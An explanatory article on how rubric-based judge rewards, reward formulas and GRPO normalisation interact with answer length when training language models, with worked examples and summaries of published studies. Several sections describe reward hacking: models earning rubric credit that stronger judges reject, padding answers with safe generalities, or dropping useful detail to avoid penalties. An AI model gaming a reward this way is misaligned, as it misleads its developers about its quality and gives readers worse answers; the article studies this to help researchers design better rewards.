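# How output length distorts judge-based rewards in reinforcement learning: short answers, negative criteria and length penalties

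## How does a judge's score become a training signal?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after the model has learnt to write by predicting text. For a mathematics problem or a programming task, an ordinary program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the tests. No such program exists for a question about a rash or a request for career advice, so developers often use a judge, a second language model that reads the first model's answer and scores it.

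The best-known length bias in judges favours long answers. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists it as verbosity bias. Short answers can also gain, but through the arithmetic that turns a judge's marks into a reward.

### Rubrics, criteria and marks

A bare request to rate an answer leaves the judge to decide what counts. A rubric settles that in advance: it is a list of weighted criteria against which the judge checks the answer. Suppose someone asks, "I burnt my hand on a pan, what should I do?" An invented rubric for this question could have four lines:

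- +4: tells the reader to cool the burn under running water for about twenty minutes
- +2: explains which burns need a doctor
- +1: suggests covering the burn with cling film or a clean dressing
- −3: recommends putting ice, butter or toothpaste on the burn

The lines with a plus sign are positive criteria, things the answer should contain, and they earn points. The butter line is a negative criterion, something the answer should avoid, and it subtracts points when it occurs. The judge decides whether each line holds for the answer, usually with a yes or no, which becomes a 1 or a 0. Some developers allow a middle mark; the judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) can give 0, 0.5 or 1.

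Real rubrics are longer, and language models write many of them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a strong model to write one for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, based on a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and about 13% of all criteria were negative ones, which the paper calls pitfalls. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for the right formula and 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, and takes off 1 point if the answer "does not mention" the risks of correcting too fast.

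That last criterion penalizes an omission, while the one about butter penalizes something the answer says. The instructions to the rubric-writing model allowed both kinds of criteria in medicine. The difference matters for length because shortening an answer makes it less likely to recommend butter but more likely to omit a warning.

Papers also differ in what a mark of 1 means for a negative criterion. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), it means that the fault is present, and the criterion keeps its negative weight. *V-Rubrics* (2026) phrases the criterion as something to avoid, so a 1 means that the fault is absent. Anyone comparing two reward formulas has to check which convention each one uses.

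### What exactly the judge scores

So far the judge has marked criteria, but it could equally score a larger or a smaller unit.

The largest unit a judge can score is the whole answer. For one baseline, Gunjal and colleagues used a judge that gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. In their "implicit" method, the judge also gives one overall rating, but it first reads the full rubric and combines the criteria without a fixed formula. This was their strongest method overall, with a relative improvement of up to 31% over the judge without a rubric on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

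When the judge grades each criterion separately, it returns one mark per line of the rubric, so the number of marks does not depend on the length of the answer.

A developer can also split the answer into sentences or factual claims and have the judge score each one, so the number of scores depends on how much the model wrote. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a related method, in which a scoring model rates each step of a mathematical solution and each token (a word or fragment of a word) receives the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. A solution with more steps has more terms in that sum. Because the number of scores varies with length, the developer has to decide what to divide the total by, and this choice can greatly affect the reward.

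### From marks to one number

The usual way to combine criterion marks is a weighted average. *Rubrics as Rewards* states it like this, with w for a criterion's weight and c for its mark of 0 or 1:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale, but negative weights can push a score above 1. The weights of the bicarbonate rubric are 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3 and −1, which add up to 21, so an answer that met every positive criterion and avoided the pitfall would score 22/21. For training, Gunjal and colleagues reworded the pitfalls as positive criteria ("The response avoids misinformation") and gave each a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Avoiding a pitfall therefore earned nearly as much in training as meeting an essential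 criterion, although in the written rubrics a pitfall carried a weight of only −1 or −2 and an essential criterion carried 5.

The burn rubric works the same way once its last criterion reads "does not recommend ice, butter or toothpaste" and has a weight of +3. The weights then total 10. An answer that meets every criterion scores 1.0. One that includes the running water and the dressing but doesn't mention doctors scores 0.8. One that recommends butter, and a doctor if the burn blisters, scores 0.2. An empty answer scores 0.3.

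The answer earns those three points, a credit for absence, because it did not trigger a negative criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes this credit in its formula, which adds the weights of avoided faults to those of satisfied positive criteria and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. *EvoRubrics* gives no such credit. It subtracts points for faults and divides by the maximum score from the positive criteria, so the butter answer gets −1/7 and the blank page gets zero. *V-Rubrics* also gives no credit for avoiding a fault, and a confirmed fault cancels the credit from the positive criteria.

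Negative criteria may have little effect in practice. When Gunjal and colleagues removed theirs, which they call pitfalls, and trained again, the score on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts was 37.2%, the same as before. They suspect that their model-written pitfalls were too vague to catch real mistakes. That seems plausible, and the result would then have little bearing on more specific negative criteria written by people who know how a model tends to fail.

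Any weighted sum also loses information because, as Shahriari, Som and Song (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, different patterns of marks can produce the same reward. On the burn rubric, an answer that mentions the water and the doctor but recommends butter scores 0.6. An answer that mentions the doctor and the dressing, doesn't recommend butter, but omits the water also scores 0.6.

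### From one number to an update

Policy gradient algorithms then use the score to update the model in training, which the field calls the "policy". In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reduces the idea to a product of two things: the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that a given token becomes more likely, and a number for how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

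Training directly on the raw reward works poorly. Rewards between 0 and 1 are never negative, so training reinforces every answer that scores above 0, and the updates are noisy. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, the expected reward, and train on the difference, which is called the advantage. An older method, PPO, trains another large model to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute. It samples several answers to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline.

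Take four answers to the burn question. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the mean is 0.7. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.00 |
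| No doctor, two sentences | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| No doctor, a full page | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| Butter, doctor if it blisters | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.67 |

The update then raises the probability of the three answers above the mean and lowers that of the butter answer. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the sound advice about blisters in the butter answer also becomes less likely. Two safeguards keep the update small. Clipping, here applied to the update rather than the reward, limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one round, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The algorithm then samples new answers and repeats the process. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.

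*OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, in case all the rewards are equal, and that the exact advantages depend on which version of the standard deviation they use. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would have given the complete answer an advantage of 0.87 and the butter answer −1.44.

Adding the same amount to all four rewards doesn't change the advantages, because the mean rises by that amount too, so only differences within the group matter. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences large. If the four rewards were 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, the last answer would get an advantage of −1.73, slightly worse than the butter answer's, even though its reward is only 0.01 below the others. A scoring rule that slightly but consistently favors one length of answer can therefore produce a full-sized training signal in groups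 where the answers are otherwise equally good.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, consider the division a bias because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers score alike. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it. Lambert sees a drawback in omitting it, because those questions include the hardest ones, where a single success among many failures is what the model should learn from.

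### When the reward goes up and the answers do not improve

The reward is a proxy, because the developer wants good advice about burns but the algorithm raises the number that the judge and the formula produce. Reward hacking occurs when a model comes to score highly on the proxy without meeting the real aim. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The burn rubric fails this demanding standard because a model could move from the full-page answer to the complete one, gain 0.2, and add dangerous advice that no criterion mentions.

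Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with one judge scoring its answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger judges checked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their verdicts did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly begun to earn credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

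So a better judge helps a lot, but it did not solve the problem. Even after the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw only the question and the answers preferred the model from before training, because the rubrics left out too much. The experiment is also limited in what it can show about short answers. The paper's formula rewards avoided faults, but every weight in the datasets was positive, so no answer earned credit for avoiding a fault.

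A narrower term is useful for the symptom. Reward inflation is a rise in reward that no rise in the quality of the answers matches. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini the training reward went on climbing after the panel's had levelled off, and the widening gap between them is inflation. That gap came from a judge's errors, but inflation does not require any. The blank page's 0.3 is a correct reading of the rubric. (Length inflation is something else again. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use it for models that learn to write more than the task needs.)

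### Two things called length normalisation

"Length normalisation" can refer to the reward or to the training loss, and confusing them leads to real mistakes.

Per-length scoring computes the reward by dividing the judge's total by the number of sentences, claims or tokens in the answer. Six points over three sentences give a reward of 2, while six points over twelve sentences give 0.5. Fixed-maximum scoring instead divides by a constant, such as the most points possible, whatever the answer's length. The *Rubrics as Rewards* formula uses fixed-maximum scoring.

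Original GRPO averages the loss, the quantity that the algorithm minimises, over each answer's tokens separately. This leaves the rewards and advantages unchanged, but for a given advantage, each token gets a smaller gradient in a longer answer. In Lambert's example, two answers have the same advantage, but the gradient per token is 0.25 in the four-token answer and 0.14 in the seven-token answer. Liu and colleagues showed that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries have since switched to averaging over all the tokens in a group together.

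Length can still distort training after a developer has corrected the loss. If the judge scores a short answer too high, the error is already in the reward that GRPO uses to compute advantages, and no way of averaging the loss removes it.

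## Why can a short answer score higher than it deserves?

In an invented example, a rubric awards up to 20 points on positive criteria and deducts up to 10 on negative ones. A model gives three answers to the same prompt. The long answer has 12 sentences, earns 16 points and loses 6, for a net score of 10. The short answer has 3 sentences, earns 9 points and loses none. The last answer is blank and scores 0. If the judge makes no mistakes and the weights match what readers need, the long answer is slightly better than the short one, so a reward that ranks the short answer first scores it higher than it deserves.

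### What to divide by

HealthBench divides net points by the positive points available. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, use the same formula for a benchmark of finance and law questions with rubrics written by professionals:

score = (points earned − points lost) / positive points available

The long answer gets 10/20, or 0.50, the short one 0.45 and the blank one 0. Avoiding a fault earns nothing here.

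Mahmoud and colleagues' formula adds credit for absence:

score = (points earned + negative points avoided) / (positive + negative points available)

The long answer avoided 4 of the 10 negative points and gets 20/30. The short answer gets 19/30. The blank answer gets 10/30 because it avoided all 10 negative points.

PRBench's second formula, the min-normalised score, subtracts the lowest total the rubric allows, here −10, from both the answer's net points and the highest possible total. The long answer therefore gets (10 + 10)/(20 + 10). The result is always the same as with Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, because adding back all the negative points has the same effect as giving credit for the ones the answer avoided.

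| Answer | Net points | HealthBench formula | With credit for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sentences | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 sentences | 9 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Blank | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

*EvoRubric* (2026), a different paper from *EvoRubrics*, divides net points by the total weight of all the criteria, so the three answers would get 0.33, 0.30 and 0.

Akyürek and colleagues chose the second formula because they wanted to compare models within categories such as legal accuracy. For some prompts, a category contains only negative criteria, which leaves the HealthBench formula with no positive points to divide by. The min-normalised score also stays the same whether the rubric penalises a mistake or rewards avoiding it. In the burn rubric, an answer that mentions the water and the dressing scores 5/7 on the HealthBench formula if the butter criterion is negative, but 8/10 if the criterion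 is rewritten as "does not recommend butter" with a weight of +3. The min-normalised score is 8/10 either way. The drawback is that an answer always gets credit for the negative criteria it avoids, so a blank answer gets full marks in a category with only negative criteria.

### How large is the free credit?

The blank answer gets a third of the points because a third of the rubric's points are for negative criteria. In real rubrics the share is usually smaller. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 8.6% of the weight was on criteria that forbid something or require the judge to check that a statement is true. On HealthBench it was 22.5%. A blank answer would probably score less than these shares, since it can't satisfy a criterion that asks for a correct statement.

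Even a rubric with only positive weights can reward an answer for leaving something out if a criterion is worded that way, as in the reworded burn rubric. In an example from the judge's instructions in *RuACT* (2026), the answer "Apples are red" satisfies the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". A developer who checks only for negative weights will miss such criteria.

On the other hand, a negative criterion for an omission gives a blank answer no credit. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show a rubric for a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop. It takes off 10 points if the answer "Fails to direct the user to call emergency", and a blank answer certainly fails to do that. The three positive criteria in the example are worth 25 points, so a blank answer would score −10/25 on the HealthBench formula and 0/35 with credit for absence.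 (Their assistant's answer earned 7 points and lost 10, and since their version of the formula clips each answer's score at zero, it would end up level with the blank one.)

### Why GRPO usually cancels the credit

A blank answer with a reward of 0.33 looks alarming in a training log, but for GRPO in its original form it makes no difference. Write P for the positive points available and N for the negative ones. For any answer to the prompt,

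score with credit = (P × HealthBench score + N) / (P + N)

With P = 20 and N = 10, this equals (2/3 × HealthBench score) + 1/3. Both fractions are the same for all three answers because the rubric determines P and N.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added third, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor of two thirds. *MO-GRPO* (2025) has the short proof. Replace every reward r by a·r + b, with a above zero. The mean μ becomes a·μ + b and the standard deviation σ becomes a·σ, so

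(a·r + b − a·μ − b) / (a·σ) = (r − μ) / σ

In the example, the advantages are +0.82 for the long answer, +0.59 for the short one and −1.41 for the blank one, whichever formula the developer picks. So training pushes the model away from the blank answer equally hard whether or not the formula gives that answer a third of the score without earning it.

The share of negative points differs between rubrics, so a and b differ between prompts, but this doesn't change the advantages either. *ViRA* (2026) proves the result for a separate a and b in every group. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked it numerically by shifting and stretching the rewards of frozen groups of answers, which left the training coefficients unchanged. The advantages stay the same even if the reward changes sign. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, maps scores from the range 0 to 1 onto −1 to 1 by doubling them and subtracting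 1. This would change our blank answer's reward from +0.33 to −0.33 and leave its advantage at −1.41.

(The tiny constant that implementations add to the standard deviation makes the cancellation very slightly inexact. It only matters when the rewards in a group are almost identical.)

The cancellation applies to training, not to reported scores. On a benchmark with these proportions, a model that returned an empty answer to every prompt would average 0.33, and the gap between it and a good model would look a third smaller than under the HealthBench formula.

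### Where the credit survives

The proof requires dividing by the standard deviation within each group, which Dr. GRPO doesn't do. Under Dr. GRPO, the HealthBench formula gives advantages of +0.18, +0.13 and −0.32, and the formula with credit gives +0.12, +0.09 and −0.21. The free third cancels out, but the advantages are still multiplied by two thirds. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes the same effect for a different rescaling of rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch doesn't correct this because, as *ViRA* points out, a single divisor can't undo factors that differ between groups.

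This halves the update for a prompt with 20 positive and 20 negative points, compared with the HealthBench formula, but doesn't change it for a prompt with no negative points. The model therefore learns least from prompts whose rubrics list the most faults, which is presumably not what whoever wrote the rubric intended. Short answers to any given prompt gain no advantage from this.

Adding another term to the reward is more dangerous. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.04 for answers under five sentences. On the HealthBench formula, the long answer still scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.49. With credit for absence, the short answer scores higher, by 0.673 to 0.667, because dividing by 30 instead of 20 shrinks the gap before the bonus from 0.05 to 0.033, which is less than the bonus. *MO-GRPO* proves more generally that rescaling one of several summed rewards can reverse GRPO's ranking.

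Multiplication causes a similar problem. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) multiplies the rubric score by a factor between 0.5 and 1, which depends on the lowest of the judge's marks for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose a slightly wordy long answer gets a factor of 0.92 and the short one gets 1. The long answer scores higher without credit for absence, by 0.46 to 0.45, but lower with it, by 0.61 to 0.63.

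Fan and Yoon avoid this by first subtracting the credit an answer would get for triggering nothing, which brings the scores back to 0.50, 0.45 and 0 before the multiplication. They also do this because their GRPO groups mix answers to two versions of a prompt, each scored with its own rubric. If both rubrics had 20 positive points, but one had 10 negative points and the other had 5, a blank answer would start at 0.33 under the first and 0.20 under the second. Subtracting a shared mean would not remove that difference.

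A threshold on the total score can also restore the credit for avoided faults. With a pass mark of 0.6, the long and the short answer both pass if avoided faults count and both fail if they don't. A threshold on individual criteria can do the opposite. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the whole reward to zero when an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. As long as one essential criterion requires some content, a blank answer gets zero reward, regardless of the faults it avoids.

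### More sentences, more chances to lose points

Unlike the mechanisms above, exposure can explain why a short answer would beat a long one under plain GRPO with a single rubric score, because it changes the net points themselves.

Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others. An answer of n sentences then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of containing at least one, which is 14% for 3 sentences and 46% for 12. If the judge deducts 4 points for each fault, the average loss is 0.2 points per sentence. With a fixed divisor of 20, the 3-sentence answer loses 0.03 on average and the 12-sentence answer loses 0.12, although the fault rate per sentence is the same in both.

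| Sentences | Chance of at least one fault | Average loss, fixed divisor of 20 | Average loss per sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The fixed-divisor column applies to a judge that deducts points for every faulty sentence. With a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, the judge deducts for the same fault only once, however often the answer repeats it. If all the risk comes from a single 4-point criterion, the long answer loses 0.09 on average rather than 0.12, so a rubric reduces the effect of length slightly.

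The extra 0.09 is small if the additional sentences earn points. Seven more positive points, as in the running example, add 0.35. But suppose both answers earn 9 points, and the long one's other nine sentences give useful explanation that no criterion covers. The average scores are then 0.42 for the short answer and 0.33 for the long one, so the short answer wins. In a group with equal numbers of both, and with every answer at its average, GRPO turns that difference into advantages of +1 and −1.

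A stricter rule increases the penalty for a fault, which a longer answer has more chances to contain. In *V-Rubrics*, one confirmed fault cancels all the credit from the positive criteria. The long answer in the running example would drop to 0 and the short one would keep its 0.45, so the ranking would reverse even with no credit for the absence of faults. If the long answer earned 16 positive points, the short one earned 9, and each sentence carried a 5% risk of a fault, the long answer would still score higher on average, 0.43 to 0.39. At a 7% risk, it would score lower.

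The 5% is close to a measured rate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They split the texts into single facts and had a language model check each one against Wikipedia and, if that failed, Google results. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were supported, so 5.5% were wrong or unsupported.

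The assumption of independence is also fairly accurate. A fact was slightly more likely to be unsupported when the one before it was unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), and the researchers found no significant link beyond that. They also planted an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date, and let GPT-4o continue. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of the facts were supported, compared with 90.8% without the planted error.

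The simple calculation wrongly assumes a constant error rate. At 500 words, 90.5% of the facts had support, so the error rate per fact had risen from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of facts grew in step with the number of words, the longest biographies contained almost nine times as many errors as the shortest, not the five times that a constant rate would give. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of the facts it states most reliably and then adds less reliable details. In descriptions of things other than people, the share of supported facts fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

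Part of the short answer's advantage is therefore deserved. A model that stops before it starts guessing has done the reader a favour.

Judges also find faults that aren't there, and a longer text gives them more opportunities. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professionally revised translations, which it treated as error-free. The researchers started with one segment of a document, a sentence or two, and added the following segments one at a time up to five, which should have left the quality unchanged. All six scoring systems gave the five-segment passages lower scores in all ten languages. Four of the six were language models that list errors and deduct points for each. On a 100-point scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, the drop ranged across languages from 1.8 to 8.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 5.4 to 13.5 for the much smaller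 Qwen3-8B. The researchers consider this too large to be explained by small flaws the revisers missed.

Judges don't necessarily dislike long texts. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared a shorter and a longer translation of the same passage, which two bilingual annotators had rated as equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B preferred the shorter one about half the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 41% of the time. The judges penalized added content, but not extra words for the same content. Translation isn't question answering, but this distinction fits the definition of exposure, which counts the claims that could contain a fault rather than the words.

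### Dividing by the answer's own length

If the problem is that deductions add up as an answer gets longer, the obvious fix is to divide the total deduction by the number of sentences. This is appealing because, as the last column of the table shows, an equally careful model loses 0.2 points per sentence whether it writes one sentence or twelve.

The division applies to the positive points as well. In the running example, the long answer gets 10/12, or 0.83 points per sentence, and the short one gets 9/3, or 3. The slightly worse answer now scores 3.6 times as high, and GRPO can't cancel this because the divisor differs from answer to answer. Shortening the answer further can raise its score again. If its three sentences earn 4, 3 and 2 points, dropping the last one raises the score from 3 to 3.5, and keeping only the first raises it to 4. A blank answer scores 0/0, which is undefined, so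 the developer has to choose a score for it. Some developers limit the advantage of short answers by setting a minimum length for the divisor.

The same thing happens when a judge marks each sentence as sound or faulty and the reward is the share of sound ones. An answer consisting of one sound sentence gets 1.0, the highest possible score. A model trained on this reward would soon learn to keep only the sentence most likely to be marked sound. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence had support, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in everything after the first. If the model kept only the first sentence, a reader who asked for a biography would get just a name, a profession and a date of birth.

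Short answers also get noisier scores. One faulty sentence out of three lowers the share of correct sentences from 1.0 to 0.67, while one out of twelve lowers it only to 0.92. At a 5% error rate, the average score is 0.95 for both lengths, but the standard deviation is 0.13 for the short answers and 0.06 for the long ones. In a mixed group, the short answers will tend to get the worst scores and also more of the perfect ones, because 86% of them contain no fault, compared with 54% of the long ones. The noise doesn't favour either length on average, but a developer who accepts only perfect scores will again favour short answers.

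One could divide only the deductions by length and divide the positive points by a fixed 20. That removes the reward for dropping good sentences, but it rewards padding. An answer that recommends butter for a burn would lose 3 points per sentence if that were its only sentence, but only 0.25 if it also had eleven harmless sentences, even though the advice would be just as harmful.

### When does cutting a sentence pay?

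With a fixed divisor, cutting a sentence raises the expected reward when the sentence loses more points than it earns, on average. With per-length scoring, a sentence has to earn much more to be worth keeping, because cutting it raises the score whenever it earns fewer net points than the answer's average sentence. For example, cutting the 2-point sentence from the short answer lowers the fixed-divisor score from 0.45 to 0.35 but raises the per-sentence score.

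With a fixed divisor, whether an answer deserves a higher reward for dropping a sentence depends on whether the points reflect the sentence's value. If the sentence recommends butter, or gives a date the model is guessing at, removing it improves the answer and the higher reward is deserved. If it explains something useful that the rubric's author didn't think of, it earns nothing and still risks a penalty, so leaving it out raises the expected reward but makes the answer worse for the reader. The same is true of a good sentence that the judge tends to mistake for a fault.

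The judge may also fail to notice that an answer is missing required content. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had been judged correct during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a particular criterion required, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore made the judges give credit less often, but the drop was much smaller than it should have been.

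Under the fixed-divisor rule, removing a piece of advice worth 4 points should lower the score by 4 points. At those rates, it would lower the score by an average of 0.72 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 1.21 with GPT-5.4-mini. If the advice is a specific dose that the model gets wrong a quarter of the time, with a 4-point penalty for each error, stating the dose brings an average penalty of 1 point. A model trained with GPT-4o-mini would then score higher by writing only that the right dose depends on the patient, while one trained with GPT-5.4-mini would score slightly higher by giving the number.

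## Do models trained on such scores become shorter?

Some models learn to write shorter answers, and others learn to write much longer ones. In one experiment, a model's answers to medical questions nearly tripled in length during training. In another, answers to tasks such as writing up clinical notes shrank by almost half. These experiments test whether a model learns to say less when saying less is safer, but none of them isolates the effect of giving credit for the absence of a fault.

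Much of the evidence comes from attempts to reduce factual errors. A language model splits each answer into claims, checks them against search results and reports the answer's precision, the share of claims that the search results support. Precision is a form of per-length scoring that measures length in claims, so a single safe claim should score higher than a detailed answer with a few mistakes.

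### Training on the share of true claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, warn of this. A model can state one correct fact far more easily than fifty without an error, yet both answers have perfect precision. They report that models trained on a factuality reward alone learnt to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Their own reward therefore has three terms:

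reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, called true claims from here on, and T is the number of all claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, with each further claim adding less than the one before. For the third, a judge compares the answer with one the model wrote before training. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

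The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example answers to about 3,000 prompts. Each example was the most precise of ten answers that the model itself had written. They then trained the model with Dr. GRPO, switching different terms of the reward on and off. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's, and the researchers averaged the results over six sets of factual questions.

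| Training | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Precision alone | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
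| All three terms (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three terms (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The ablation doesn't support the warning. Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points over the original model and also increased the number of true claims. But the answers got worse in another way, winning only 43.5% of the comparisons.

The +1 in the divisor might explain why the answers didn't shrink. With it, an answer with one true claim scores 1/2, while an answer with fifty true claims scores 50/51, or about 0.98. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They point out that at any fixed precision, the first term rises with the number of claims.

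The +1 has a real but tiny effect at these lengths. After the supervised stage, an average answer had 17.5 true claims at 55.9% precision, or about 31 claims in total. The +1 lowered its score from 0.56 to roughly 0.54. Adding more claims at the same precision could therefore raise the score by at most 0.02, whereas the rise in precision during the rest of the training, from 55.9% to 69.7%, raised it by about 0.14. The +1 stops a model from shrinking its answers to a single claim, but it can't be the main reason true claims went from 17.5 to 30.0.

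Padding is a better explanation. Suppose the model adds one claim with probability p of being true. The expected score changes from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an increase whenever p is greater than F/(T + 1), the current score. After the supervised stage this threshold was 54%, and under plain precision it would have been 56%. Almost any sentence from an introductory textbook is more likely to be true than either threshold requires. Ten extra claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, would raise the score from 0.54 to 0.64.

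Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Per-length scoring thus rewards cutting claims that are less reliable than the answer's average and adding claims that are more reliable. Whether a model mostly cuts or adds depends on its initial precision. A model that starts at 56% can easily raise its score by adding safe generalities, but at 95% few claims are reliable enough to raise the average, so the model has more to gain from cutting.

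The rest of the table fits this account. Rewarding detail raised both detail and precision, although precision would be expected to fall somewhat as the model goes beyond what it knows best. The share of wins dropped to 36.9%, and the researchers found more general statements in the answers that were correct but had little to do with the question. Adding the comparison with the old model's answer made the new answers relevant again and brought the share of wins to 54.4%, but it didn't make the answers more detailed. With the larger weight on detail, the model produced 88% more true claims than the original but lost more comparisons than it won.

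Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a different model in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same kind of claim-by-claim score. The model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. In the paper's examples, the trained model replaces informative details with high-level statements that are trivially true.

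### A reproduction with shorter answers

The supervised stage of the Meta study did shorten the answers. True claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, while precision rose by 10.9 points. The researchers had picked the example answers by plain precision, without the +1, and precise answers tend to be short because they leave out doubtful claims. The stage also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so the choice of examples may not be the only cause. To limit the risk of shorter answers in another training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

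The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues used the same base model as the original study, but it ran for only 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their first run, shown in the table below, also left out the comparison with the old model's answer. Precision rose by roughly a tenth as much as in the original study, and the number of true claims fell.

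| | Precision, published | Precision, reproduced | True claims, published | True claims, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Fact-seeking instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

Almost none of the shortening came from the reinforcement learning, so this is not a case of a factuality reward making a model terse. The supervised stage had already cut the average answer to fact-seeking instructions from 21.9 sentences to 14.8. In a separate evaluation, the model had 10.3 true claims per biography and 17.1 per fact-seeking instruction after the supervised stage alone, and 10.1 and 17.6 after a rerun of the 400 reinforcement learning steps, this time with the comparison in the reward. Over the 400 steps of the first run, the average reward rose by only 0.014. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge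 that their run shows the limits of a tenth of the training, not of the method.

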